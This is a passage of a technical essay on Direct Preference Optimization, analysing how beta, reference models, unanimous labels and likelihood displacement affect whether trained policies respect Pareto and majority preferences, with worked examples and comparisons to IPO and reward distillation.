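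In a simplified version where each round reaches its optimum on the same labels before the reference changes, every round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(y)/beta). After k rounds, the reward gap therefore counts k times against the original head start. In the worked case, a passes b in the second round, when the probabilities are 0.63 for a, 0.29 for b and 0.08 for c. In the seventh round c also passes b, and the output ranking becomes a≻c≻b, the same as the reward ranking. Refreshing the reference thus first repairs the Pareto reversal and later brings the majority failure into the output. By that point a has more than 99.9% of the probability, so the order of b and c hardly matters to users.

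This loss of variety is a known risk of repeated training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each model supplies the next round's reference and some of its comparison data. The main results are for identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO with a squared loss, but the paper reports similar behavior for DPO. When updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the current model, the policy can collapse onto a few responses, or oscillate without settling if majority preferences form a cycle. The paper also identifies gentler settings that guarantee convergence.

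### Which order the axioms should govern

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the Pareto axiom on the policy's output probabilities. If everyone ranks y above y′, the policy must give y at least as much probability as y′. The trained model in the worked case violates this axiom because it gives a 0.28 and b 0.60, even though everyone ranks a above b. The paper says that RLHF satisfies the axiom, but only for a version without regularization, which always gives the response with the highest Borda score. It treats DPO separately, as a method that adds the KL penalty, and this penalty makes the violation possible.

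Their baseline rule doesn't need a reference model to choose among a fixed set of responses. It gives each response a probability proportional to its lowest preference share against any other response. In the three-response example, those shares are 0.6 for a, 0 for b and 0.4 for c. They add up to one, so they are also the probabilities. A response that everyone ranks below some other response gets zero, so the rule cannot violate Pareto.

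The argument for judging the model's own probabilities is that people are affected by its output, not its implicit reward. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that a reward with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them. If every annotator prefers a to b but the model still writes b twice as often as a, it helps users little that b was even more common before training.

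The opposing argument is that annotators judged which of two texts was better, not how often the model should write either one. The reference model supplies other information, such as what fluent text looks like and how long answers usually are, so on this view it is fairer to judge a training method by the changes it makes to that model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* in effect takes this approach. It states its ranking axioms in terms of output probabilities when the reference model is uniform. For any other reference model, it uses each response's log-ratio to the reference, which is the implicit reward up to a constant factor.

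Some experimental evidence supports keeping the prior. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. Once the model had moved far from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, so training the model to rank more pairs correctly was making the generated text worse. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also describes work in which policies not anchored to a reference model degenerated by assigning extreme probabilities.

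*FocalPO* (2025) supports the same conclusion, though less directly. It puts less weight than DPO does on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order, and it outperformed DPO. Putting more weight on those pairs did worse than DPO. These results need not contradict HyPO, which improved results by strengthening the training signal on difficult pairs. HyPO defines difficulty by the reference model's probabilities and FocalPO by the implicit reward, so a pair can be difficult under one definition but not the other.

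These results justify having a prior, but not every preference it contains. The annotators read both responses in full and could judge their fluency, so if they all still chose a, the higher probability that the reference model gives b adds little evidence about which response is better. The difference in probability then mostly reflects length and phrasing. A stock phrase like "You're welcome." can get a higher probability than an answer that can be worded in a thousand ways, because that answer's probability is split among all the wordings.

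Comparing kinds of answer instead of strings removes most of that difficulty. If all the wordings of an answer have the same reward, their combined probability follows the same formula, with their combined reference probability in place of π_ref(y). A long, helpful reply may then be likely as a kind even though each wording of it is very unlikely. Pareto on probabilities is a reasonable requirement for kinds of answer. It is also reasonable for two strings of equal length that differ only in substance, because neither fluency nor length would justify a higher probability for the answer that everyone rejects.

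A developer can check this without computing the probability of any string. They can sample many responses to a prompt, group them by the kind of answer they give, and see whether one kind appears more often than another that everyone prefers. Neither ranking accuracy on fixed pairs nor reward accuracy can show this.

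## What beta changes and what it does not

Beta sets how much a difference in implicit reward shifts the model's probabilities, so it helps determine whether a preferred answer overcomes a low starting probability. It may also affect the implicit rewards, depending on what the policy can represent.

### Tabular, log-linear and neural policies

For a tabular policy, beta does not change which implicit rewards minimize the DPO loss. The loss depends on the model's probabilities only through those rewards, and a tabular policy can produce any rewards at any beta. Beta determines only the log-ratios needed to produce them. In the three-response example, a's implicit reward exceeds b's by 1.55 whether beta is 10 or 0.01, but the gap between their log-ratios is 0.155 in the first case and 155 in the second. Provided that the loss has a finite minimum, which unanimous labels can prevent, changing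 beta can neither cause nor fix the majority failure in the ranking by implicit reward.

For a log-linear policy, beta only rescales the parameter change θ − θ₀. The fitted weights w = beta · (θ − θ₀) stay the same, so dividing beta by ten multiplies the parameter change by ten. In the six-response example, everyone prefers c' to c, but the fitted w scores c about 0.05 higher than c' at every beta. No beta fixes this reversal, and lowering beta makes the output worse. If the reference model produces the two responses equally often, the trained model produces c about 1.05 times as often as c' when beta is 1, 1.6 times as often when it is 0.1, and 130 times as often when it is 0.01.

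For a neural network, changing beta changes which implicit rewards the policy can represent. Each setting of the parameters gives every response a log-ratio, and the implicit reward is beta times that log-ratio, so changing beta scales the whole set of available rewards. A tabular policy can represent every reward, and a log-linear policy can represent a linear subspace of them. Scaling leaves both of these sets unchanged, but it changes a neural network's set because that set is curved.

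Changing beta can change how DPO ranks responses even when the labels stay the same, as a policy with one parameter shows. Suppose the policy gives a, b and c probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(θ²) and 1, with θ = 0 as the reference model. Relative to c, the implicit rewards are beta · θ for a and beta · θ² for b. Annotators compare only a with c, and 73% choose a, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. DPO then sets θ to 1/beta, so b's implicit reward is also 1/beta. When beta is 10, b's reward is 0.1 and the ranking is a≻b≻c. When beta is 0.5, b's reward is 2 and b ranks first. Annotators never judged b, but the same is true of almost everything a real model could write.

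With a large enough beta, this curvature hardly matters, and the policy behaves like Gopalan and colleagues' log-linear approximation. They assume a beta much greater than 1 but don't give a value for any particular network. Developers normally choose far smaller values, so the log-linear results are a less reliable guide to what real models learn.

### The output at three values of beta

Even when the implicit rewards stay fixed, the model's probabilities change with beta. In the three-response example with the reference model that gives a 0.08, b 0.80 and c 0.12, the fitted rewards are 1.546 for a, 0 for b and 0.305 for c. The trained model's probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by exp(r/beta) and then rescaled to sum to 1.

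| Beta | a | b | c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.12 | b≻a≻c |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.08 | a≻b≻c |
| 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.000002 | 0.000006 | a≻c≻b |

A response becomes more probable than b when its reward advantage over b, divided by beta, exceeds b's log-probability advantage under the reference policy. For a, this means 1.546/beta > log(0.80/0.08) = 2.303, so beta must be below about 0.67. For c, it means 0.305/beta > log(0.80/0.12) = 1.897, so beta must be below about 0.16.

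When beta is above 0.67, the model writes b more often than a, even though everyone prefers a to b. Above about 3.06, it also writes c more often than a, so it keeps the reference order b≻c≻a. Between 0.16 and 0.67, the model's order matches the majority's, a≻b≻c. Below 0.16, the model writes c more often than b, so the majority failure in the implicit rewards also appears in the output.

In the middle range of beta, the trained model matches the majority ranking only because the reference model gives b a higher probability than c. If we swap those two probabilities, c ranks above b at every beta. The match also fails in a second population, where 85% prefer a to b, 75% prefer a to c and 55% prefer c to b. The Borda sums are still 1.6 for a, 0.8 for c and 0.6 for b, so the fitted rewards are unchanged, and so is the trained model at every beta. With beta at 0.5 the model still ranks a≻b≻c,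 but the majority ranking is now a≻c≻b.

### The two limits

The trained model puts all its probability on the response with the highest fitted reward as beta falls toward zero, and returns to the reference model as beta grows without limit. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves both limits for populations in which every preference share lies strictly between 0 and 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proposition. The three-response example violates this assumption because everyone prefers a to b, but its fitted rewards are finite, so the limits still follow from the formula for the optimum.

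At the upper limit of beta, whether the output respects either axiom depends only on the reference model. At the lower limit, the model always writes the response with the highest Borda score, provided annotators compare all pairs equally often. In the three-response example, that response is a, the Condorcet winner. In the altered example, where the other 40% rank b≻c≻a, it is b, although a is still the Condorcet winner.

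Both papers criticize the lower limit because it removes all variety. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, exactly one policy reproduces the preference shares, meaning π(a)/(π(a) + π(b)) equals P(a≻b) for every pair. Hu et al. argue that a training method should approach this policy when its trade-off parameter is small and the reference model when it is large. They prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO can do both. In a simulation where the matching policy had probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO with beta at 0.00001 put all the probability on the first response.

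They also object that DPO changes the model even where the reference model is already right. Suppose 60% of people prefer a to b, and a makes up 60% of the reference model's outputs that are either a or b. At the optimum, DPO raises that share to 69% with beta at 1 and to 99% with beta at 0.1. They prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed beta that improves the model on prompts where the reference is poor also makes it worse on prompts where the reference is ideal.

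These criticisms are fair if the aim is to reproduce the population's shares, though the papers acknowledge that the right aim may depend on the application. DPO can match the shares exactly at beta = 1 if the reference model gives all responses equal probability, but it generally cannot with other references. The criticisms have little bearing on the majority failure. One replacement loss the papers propose is log(1 + π(l)/π(w)) for each label, plus a penalty for moving away from the reference. Without the penalty, this is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-probabilities as the rewards, so c still ranks above b in the three-response example.

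### Values used in practice

Developers usually set beta well below 1. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard default, and Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, gives the standard range as 0.01 to 0.2. The much larger values in some reports are for a length-normalized version of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For two responses of 500 tokens each, a beta of 5 in that version acts like 0.01 in ordinary DPO. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025), reports on two families of open models, use 5. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses 25 for the first of two DPO stages of a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the second.

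Many comparisons favor low values of beta. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.2% with beta at 0.01, 8.7% at 0.1 and 6.6% at 0.8. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested online DPO with values from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest gave the best ratings. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025) found that higher values made training more stable but seemed to limit peak performance.

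No single value of beta is best in every setting, though. In the legal experiments, accuracy peaked at 0.1, and a beta of 0.01 made the model lose some of its ability to follow instructions. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored best at 0.02 and degenerated at 0.001. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied beta and the learning rate together on five sizes of Qwen3. On one dataset, the best overall setting always had beta at 0.01, the lowest value they tried. On the two largest models, that dataset's best setting was the worst of the nine they tried on another dataset. All these experiments measured answer quality, and none checked either voting axiom.

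A beta between 0.01 and 0.1 is below both thresholds in the three-response example, so at the optimum the model would rank a above b, in line with the unanimous preference, and c above b. At 0.1, though, it would write b or c less than once in 100,000 responses. The thresholds for individual strings can be far lower. In the training pair where the reference model's log-probability for "You're welcome." was 457.6 higher than for a long reply, a reward lead of 1.55 would make the long reply more probable only if beta were below about 0.0034.

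### When training stops early

The thresholds apply to a model that has reached the minimum of its loss, but training often ends sooner. *Apertus 1.5* describes a single pass over the data in each DPO stage. *Olmo 3* reports that performance rose with training up to a point that depended on the task, then fell. Hu and colleagues (2024) prove that limits on training such as early stopping can break the equivalence between DPO and two-stage training, even with an ideal reward model. They illustrate this by adding the same penalty on the policy to both methods. The two resulting policies agreed without the penalty and differed more as it grew.

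Beta also affects the speed of training. Let Δ be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. Kruzhilov points out that the slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size

beta · σ(−beta · Δ),

which is beta/2 at the start. Under plain gradient descent, a smaller beta therefore means smaller steps, even though the optimum is further away. If training effectively stops when the slope falls to some tolerance τ, the gap it reaches is

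Δ = (1/beta) · log(beta/τ − 1) for beta above 2τ,

and the model never leaves the reference if beta is 2τ or less. The gap is largest when beta is about 4.6τ. With τ at 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov estimated for one set of runs, the formula gives 0 for a beta of 0.001, about 424 for 0.002, 275 for 0.01 and 51 for 0.1. The runs followed this pattern. The trained model's divergence from the reference was 0.83 per token with beta at 0.002 and 0.54 with beta at 0.01, and it hardly changed at the smallest values.

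This explains why people describe beta in opposite ways. *SP^2DPO* (2026) says that larger values enforce stronger updates and smaller ones tie the model more closely to the reference. That is true of the first steps of plain gradient descent, but at the optimum, larger values keep the model closer to the reference.

Most developers use optimizers such as AdamW instead of plain gradient descent. AdamW divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels the extra factor of beta unless beta is extremely small. Kruzhilov calculates that the cancellation works well throughout the standard range. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the divergence recorded at peak performance rose from 0.061 with beta at 0.1 to 0.887 with beta at 0.002, which fits the usual description of beta.

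The training loss is a poor measure of how far a model has moved from the reference. Two of Kruzhilov's runs, with beta at 0.01 and 0.02 and learning rates chosen to compensate, had almost identical validation losses, but their divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about three and their win rates by about 14 percentage points. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest validation loss gave the smallest Qwen3 model its worst overall chat performance.

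Stopping training early doesn't prevent the majority failure in DPO's implicit rewards. At the start, the model predicts a share of one half for every pair. For a tabular policy with one parameter per response, the first step of plain gradient descent therefore changes each implicit reward in proportion to the response's Borda sum minus half the number of opponents. In the three-response example, the changes are proportional to +0.6 for a, −0.2 for c and −0.4 for b, so c is ahead of b after one step. If the steps are small, c stays ahead, because whenever two rewards are equal, the response with the higher Borda sum gains more.

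The output takes longer to reflect this order. With reference probabilities of 0.08, 0.80 and 0.12 for a, b and c, and beta at 0.01, a becomes more probable than b once its log-ratio is 2.30 higher than b's. c does not pass b until a's log-ratio is about 9.5 higher than b's. If training stops between those two points, the model produces the majority ranking, again only because the reference model favored b over c. If it stops before the first point, the model still produces b more often than a, although the optimum at the same beta would almost never produce b.

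## What happens when all the labels for a pair agree

When all the labels for an isolated pair favor one response, widening the implicit-reward gap always lowers the DPO loss. For a label that prefers w to l, the loss is −log σ(t), where t is the reward gap, and its slope, −(1 − σ(t)), is negative at every finite t. The loss falls from 0.693 at a gap of 0 to 0.049 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. If only 60% of the labels favored the response, DPO would stop widening the gap when the predicted share reached 60%. When the labels are unanimous, only comparisons with other responses can limit the gap, as in the three-response example, where everyone prefers a to b but the fitted gap is 1.55.

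### When a finite fit exists

The labels define a graph with an arrow from x to y whenever at least one label prefers x to y. The Bradley–Terry loss has a finite minimizer, unique up to an added constant, exactly when every response can be reached from every other by following arrows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) credits this condition to Zermelo and Ford and gives an equivalent version. For any split of the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that some label prefers to one in the other group.

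Suppose a group of responses never loses to the rest. Adding a positive constant to the reward of every response in the group doesn't affect comparisons inside it, and it improves the fit of every comparison the group won against outsiders. If there are any such comparisons, a larger constant always fits better, so no finite rewards minimize the loss. If there are none, the constant has no effect on the loss, so the data don't determine it.

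In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) work out what the fit predicts when the condition fails. If arrows lead from x to y and also back, the predicted share for x over y is strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from x to y, the predicted share is 1, even if nobody compared x with y directly. If they lead in neither direction, any share is compatible with the best fit.

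The three-response example (60% a≻b≻c, 40% c≻a≻b) meets the condition, because arrows lead from b to c and from c back to a. If the minority's ranking changes to a≻c≻b, everyone prefers a to both other responses. No arrow then leads to a, and its predicted share against each of them is 1. The comparisons with a drop out of the fit, leaving a gap of 0.405 between b and c in b's favor. The fitted order is a≻b≻c, the majority ranking. In the original example, c overtook b because it sometimes beat a, which it never does here.

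The last case is a set of separate pairs with one label each, such as w₁ over l₁ and w₂ over l₂. The predicted share is 1 within each pair, but the data don't determine how w₁ compares with w₂ or l₂. This case is closest to real preference data, which often have only one or two pairs per prompt.

A small sample can fail the condition even if the population meets it. With n independent labels on each pair of the three-response example, the fit is finite only if at least one label prefers b to c and at least one prefers c to a. This happens with probability (1 − 0.4ⁿ)(1 − 0.6ⁿ), which is 24% for one label per pair, 73% for three and 91% for five. Bong and Rinaldo prove more generally that the condition is likely to hold when there are enough comparisons, the compared pairs connect the responses well, and no response is overwhelmingly better than its opponents.

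### Why beta does not limit the gap

Beta is supposed to keep the trained model near the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that it can't do this when the labels for a pair are unanimous. Suppose there are two responses, y and y′, and everyone prefers y. If the reward gap is t, the optimal model's odds of y′ against y are the reference odds times exp(−t/beta). These odds go to zero as t grows without limit, for any positive beta. Raising beta from 0.1 to 100 only means that the gap has to be a thousand times larger to produce the same probabilities.

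The problem is worse with few labels, because a small sample is often unanimous when the population isn't. If 80% of people prefer y, three labels all favor y with probability 0.8³, or 0.51. A single label is always unanimous, and in this example it favors the less popular response one time in five. DPO then drives the probability of the more popular response toward zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on three responses with one label per pair, favoring a over b, b over c and a over c. They trained a tabular policy from a uniform reference for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds. At every beta they tried, DPO converged to a policy that always produces a. In another experiment, they report that DPO removes a response that never wins. The dataset printed for that experiment doesn't contain the response, which is probably a misprint, because nothing in the DPO loss would then favor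 lowering its probability.

One of their examples is harder to accept. Response 4 beats each of the other three with a 75% share. Response 1 beats response 2 with a 99% share but loses to responses 3 and 4 by 75 to 25. They report that DPO with beta at 0.1 picks response 1, and attribute this to the 99% share. But the Borda sums are 2.25 for response 4 and 1.49 for response 1, so DPO's optimum ranks response 4 first if all pairs are equally common. The reported result must have another cause, perhaps uneven sampling or an error in the printed shares.

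### Optima that avoid the preferred responses

An infinite gap between w and l requires π(l)/π(w) to go to zero, which can happen without w becoming likely. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences when no response appears in more than one pair, each pair has one label, and the policy has a free parameter for every response.

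Their Proposition 1 states that, for any positive beta, every global minimum of the DPO loss makes the odds of each winner against its loser infinite relative to the reference odds. The loss on each pair can approach zero without affecting any other pair, so the total loss can also approach zero. It does so only if these relative odds grow without limit for every pair.

If the reference model gives every response some probability, a policy reaches this minimum exactly when the total probability of the losers goes to zero and every winner keeps a positive probability (Corollary 1). The winners' total probability can be arbitrarily small, and the rest can go to responses that appear in no comparison.

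Suppose a prompt has five possible responses. Annotators preferred w₁ to l₁ and w₂ to l₂, and nobody judged the last response, u, which is garbled text. The reference model gives each response a probability of 0.2, and beta is 0.1.

| Policy | Each winner | Each loser | u | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Writes the winners | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻²¹ | almost 0 | 0.0100 |
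| Writes garbled text | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.98 | 0.0063 |

The policy that writes garbled text 98% of the time has the lower loss, because its losers are less likely relative to its winners. Making the losers rarer would bring either policy's loss as close to zero as desired.

The corollary describes which policies are optimal, but it doesn't imply that training will find the bad ones. For a tabular policy with one logit per response, a gradient step raises the logits of the winners, lowers those of the losers and leaves the logit of u unchanged. Starting from the reference, plain gradient descent therefore moves toward the policy that gives each winner a probability of 0.5. But in a real model, responses share parameters, so an update that separates w from l also changes u.

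Fisch and colleagues illustrate this with a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently. For example, consider a model that writes three-word answers from a four-word vocabulary, where the only label prefers "good clear answer" to "good vague answer". DPO can separate the two only by making "clear" more likely and "vague" less likely. If all four words start out equally likely, the preferred answer's probability rises from 1.6% to at most 2.2%, then falls toward zero as the probability of "clear clear clear" rises toward one. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability in this model generally moves toward answers that repeat whatever most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, and that the preferred answer's probability falls faster when the two are similar.

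They argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they seem, because datasets have few labels per pair and models have far more parameters than there are examples. But even a very large network isn't tabular for texts outside the dataset. The bag-of-words example is a better guide to how training goes wrong, even though it is much simpler than any language model.

### Unanimity inside and outside the dataset

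When everyone prefers the same response in a separate pair, DPO's optimum satisfies Pareto whether responses are ranked by implicit reward or by probability. The preferred response has the higher probability because the infinite reward gap outweighs any lead the reference model gave the other response.

The unanimous pair in the three-response example is less protected from reversal, because c connects b back to a and keeps the gap finite. Adding comparisons with a divisive response thus makes the fit finite and better determined, but it can also reverse a unanimous preference in the output.

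In practice, separate pairs are less protected than they would be at the optimum. Under plain gradient descent, the gap on such a pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training always stops at a finite gap. That gap may be far too small for a long reply with a very low reference probability.

The loss doesn't determine how the policy ranks responses that nobody compared. Everyone would presumably prefer w₁ to the garbled response u, but some optimal policies respect that preference and others reverse it. If we define unanimity by the labels, as Xiao and colleagues do, a reversal isn't a Pareto violation, because no label involves u. If we define it by what people prefer, which is more useful for a deployed model, DPO doesn't guarantee Pareto here, even for a tabular policy. The Borda theorem's guarantee doesn't apply because the theorem assumes that annotators compare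 every pair equally often.

Chains of labels provide some protection. If a wins every comparison with b, b wins every comparison with c, and there are no other comparisons, the optimum puts a above c even though nobody compared them. Arrows lead from a to c but not back, so Butler and Whelan's result gives a predicted share of 1 for a over c.

### What an explicit reward model adds

With unanimous labels, the optimum for a Bradley–Terry reward model is also an infinite reward difference between the two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that two-stage training is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which then underfits unanimous labels. The policy therefore optimizes a finite reward, and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

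The statistics paper *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) gives a simple way to keep rewards finite, which is to alter the recorded wins slightly so that arrows lead from every response to every other. For a pair with one label, adding a tenth of a win to each side lowers the winner's share from 100% to 92% and the fitted reward gap from infinity to 2.4.

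The policy can move far from the reference even when the reward gap is finite. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 3, which corresponds to a predicted share of 95%, multiplies the odds of w against l by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Underfitting makes a practical difference only when beta is larger or when reinforcement learning stops before it reaches the optimum.

The more important difference is that two-stage training has to give u a reward. The labels don't determine that reward for a tabular reward model either, but a penalty on large rewards would set it to 0. If the gap is 3, each winner would get 1.5 and each loser −1.5. When beta is 1, there is then exactly one optimal policy, which gives each winner a probability of 0.43, each loser 0.02 and u 0.10. If the reward model wrongly gave u a reward of 3, the policy would produce u 68% of the time. That is a serious failure too, but a developer could find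 it by scoring garbled text with the reward model.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, explain what DPO loses by skipping this step. They prove that the DPO loss follows from the usual two-stage objective and equally from an altered one, whose penalty covers only responses that appear in the dataset. Under the altered objective, moving probability onto an uncompared response costs nothing, so all the leftover probability goes to whichever uncompared response has the highest reward. If that reward is R, the optimal probability of each compared response is

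π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − R)/beta − 1).

The differences between implicit rewards are the same as under the usual objective, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But if R is at least r(y), y ends up with at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability. They consider this condition mild because almost all possible responses are uncompared, and one of those will probably have a higher reward.

In the five-response example with beta at 1, suppose the winners and u each have a reward of 1.5 and the losers each have a reward of −1.5. The usual penalty gives u a probability of 0.32 and the altered penalty gives it 0.85, although the reward gap within each pair is 3 in both cases. Missing comparisons can therefore leave the policy undetermined even when the labels are not unanimous and every gap is finite.

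### Preferred responses that become less likely

Several groups have observed that DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response as well as the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as rewordings, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

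To rule out complicated causes, they trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. They first gave each model ordinary training on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO. The table lists some of the largest drops during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
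|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of No and of Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of No; yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens were opposites, the probability mostly moved to versions of the preferred word with a different capital letter or a leading space. When they were similar in meaning, some of it moved to words that mean the opposite of the preferred one. Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, multiple training examples, long responses or the initial round of training. The single-prompt results show that it can occur without the first three, and it also occurred in models that skipped the initial round.

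This result follows from how a language model scores possible next tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of its own vector and a hidden vector that summarizes the text so far. Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, for agreement and emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−1.2, 1). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of their difference, (0.2, −1). If the token vectors stay fixed, moving the hidden vector by this amount changes the score of "Never" by −1.24, "No" by −0.2 and "Yes" by +0.2. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", which matches the label, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

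With beta at 0.1, the log-odds of No over Never must change by about 46 for the predicted share to reach 99%. Over the same training, the odds of Yes over No grow by a factor of about 50 million. If every annotator would have preferred No to Yes, the output violates a unanimous preference even though the model has learned the only label it received. Razin and colleagues prove a more general result in which the token vectors also change. Displacement is stronger when the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens point in similar directions, and the tokens aligned with the difference between the two gain most.

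For longer responses, they derive a similarity score from the model's hidden vectors. The score is the dot product of the two responses' summed vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The preferred responses' probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the drops.

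Most worryingly, DPO made two chat models refuse less often when Razin and colleagues used it to teach them to refuse unsafe requests. The response pairs were sampled from the models themselves, which already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

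Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training, since DPO often makes models better at following instructions. Mathematics may be an exception. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO worsened mathematical reasoning, and suggests that displacement matters more there because few responses are correct.

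Later studies report the same tendency in other models. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that the probabilities of both responses can fall when Pythia 410M is trained with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, while other outputs the model was already confident about become more likely. In *ACPO* (2026), which trained models on images and text, the preferred response's implicit reward rose at first, then declined after about 1,000 steps. It ended near +2, and the rejected response's ended near −25. The positive value means the preferred response was still more likely than under the reference model, so this run does not show the full displacement that Razin and colleagues define.

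### Distilling a finite reward

Fisch and colleagues propose to train a reward model after all, but without reinforcement learning. For any two responses y and y′, their distillation loss is the square of

(r(y) − r(y′)) − beta · log( π(y)·π_ref(y′) / (π(y′)·π_ref(y)) ),

where r comes from the explicit reward model. The implicit-reward gap now has a finite target, so it stops growing when it reaches that target.

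They prove that the same policy minimizes this loss and is optimal under two-stage training. The proof requires finite rewards, a reference model that gives every response some probability, and training pairs that cover all possible responses. The last condition is hard to meet because the natural choice is to reuse the pairs from the preference dataset, which may not cover every response. In the five-response example, reusing those pairs would fix the odds of each winner against its loser but still allow a policy that writes u 98% of the time.

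A second proposal fixes this problem by adding a penalty proportional to KL(π_ref ‖ π). This reverses the order of the two models in the usual penalty, and it becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to anything that the reference model might write. Suppose that beta is 1, the target gap is 3, and the penalty is just strong enough to choose among policies that meet the target. The best policy then gives probability 0.38 to each winner, 0.02 to each loser and 0.20 to u, which is the same probability that the reference model gave to u. The same penalty can be added to ordinary DPO, where it also keeps the gaps finite.

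Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won anywhere from 20% to 80% of the pairs. Distillation, especially with the extra penalty, did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. The same reward model generated the labels and measured quality, so the experiment gives little evidence about what happens when people disagree. If the distilled reward is a Bradley–Terry fit to split preferences, the policy also learns that reward's Borda ranking, including the majority failure.

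In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several policies on different parts of the data, without a separate reward model, and combine them to favor a response only if the policies agree on it. For tabular policies, their guarantee requires the data to cover the responses of one good policy, whereas guarantees for DPO require the data to cover those of every policy it might learn.

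Pipano and colleagues instead change the penalty from which DPO derives its loss. Their version, SquaredPO, in effect divides beta by π(y)/π_ref(y), so the penalty gets stronger as a response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It performed about as well as DPO on Llama 3 8B and reduced displacement. The name "displacement-resistant" overstates the theoretical result, which is that the altered objective raises the upper limit from 37% of the reference probability to 100%. This allows preferred responses to keep their probability but doesn't guarantee that they will.

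### Identity preference optimization

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite gap to the log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model, log(p/(1 − p)), which grow without limit as a share p approaches 1. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses the share itself as the reward. For each label, it minimizes the square of

log( π(w)·π_ref(l) / (π(l)·π_ref(w)) ) − 1/(2·beta).

The log-ratio gap thus has a finite target even when every label agrees. With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference for w, the optimal probability of w is σ(1/(2·beta)), which is 0.62 when beta is 1 and 0.993 when beta is 0.1. DPO would move this probability toward 1 in both cases.

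A method that always stays near the reference model, as IPO does, can't guarantee that its output satisfies Pareto by following every unanimous preference. Suppose that everyone prefers a to b, these are the only two responses, and the reference model writes b ten times as often as a. With beta at 1, IPO multiplies the odds of a by only 1.65, so the trained model still writes b about six times as often. It writes a more often than b only if beta is below about 0.22. DPO would make a more likely than b at any beta if training continued long enough.

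IPO also leaves the probabilities of uncompared responses undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses where nobody compares the third and infinitely many policies minimize the loss. Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they repeated their single-prompt experiments with IPO. Bounding the gap therefore solves only the part of the problem that comes from unanimous labels.

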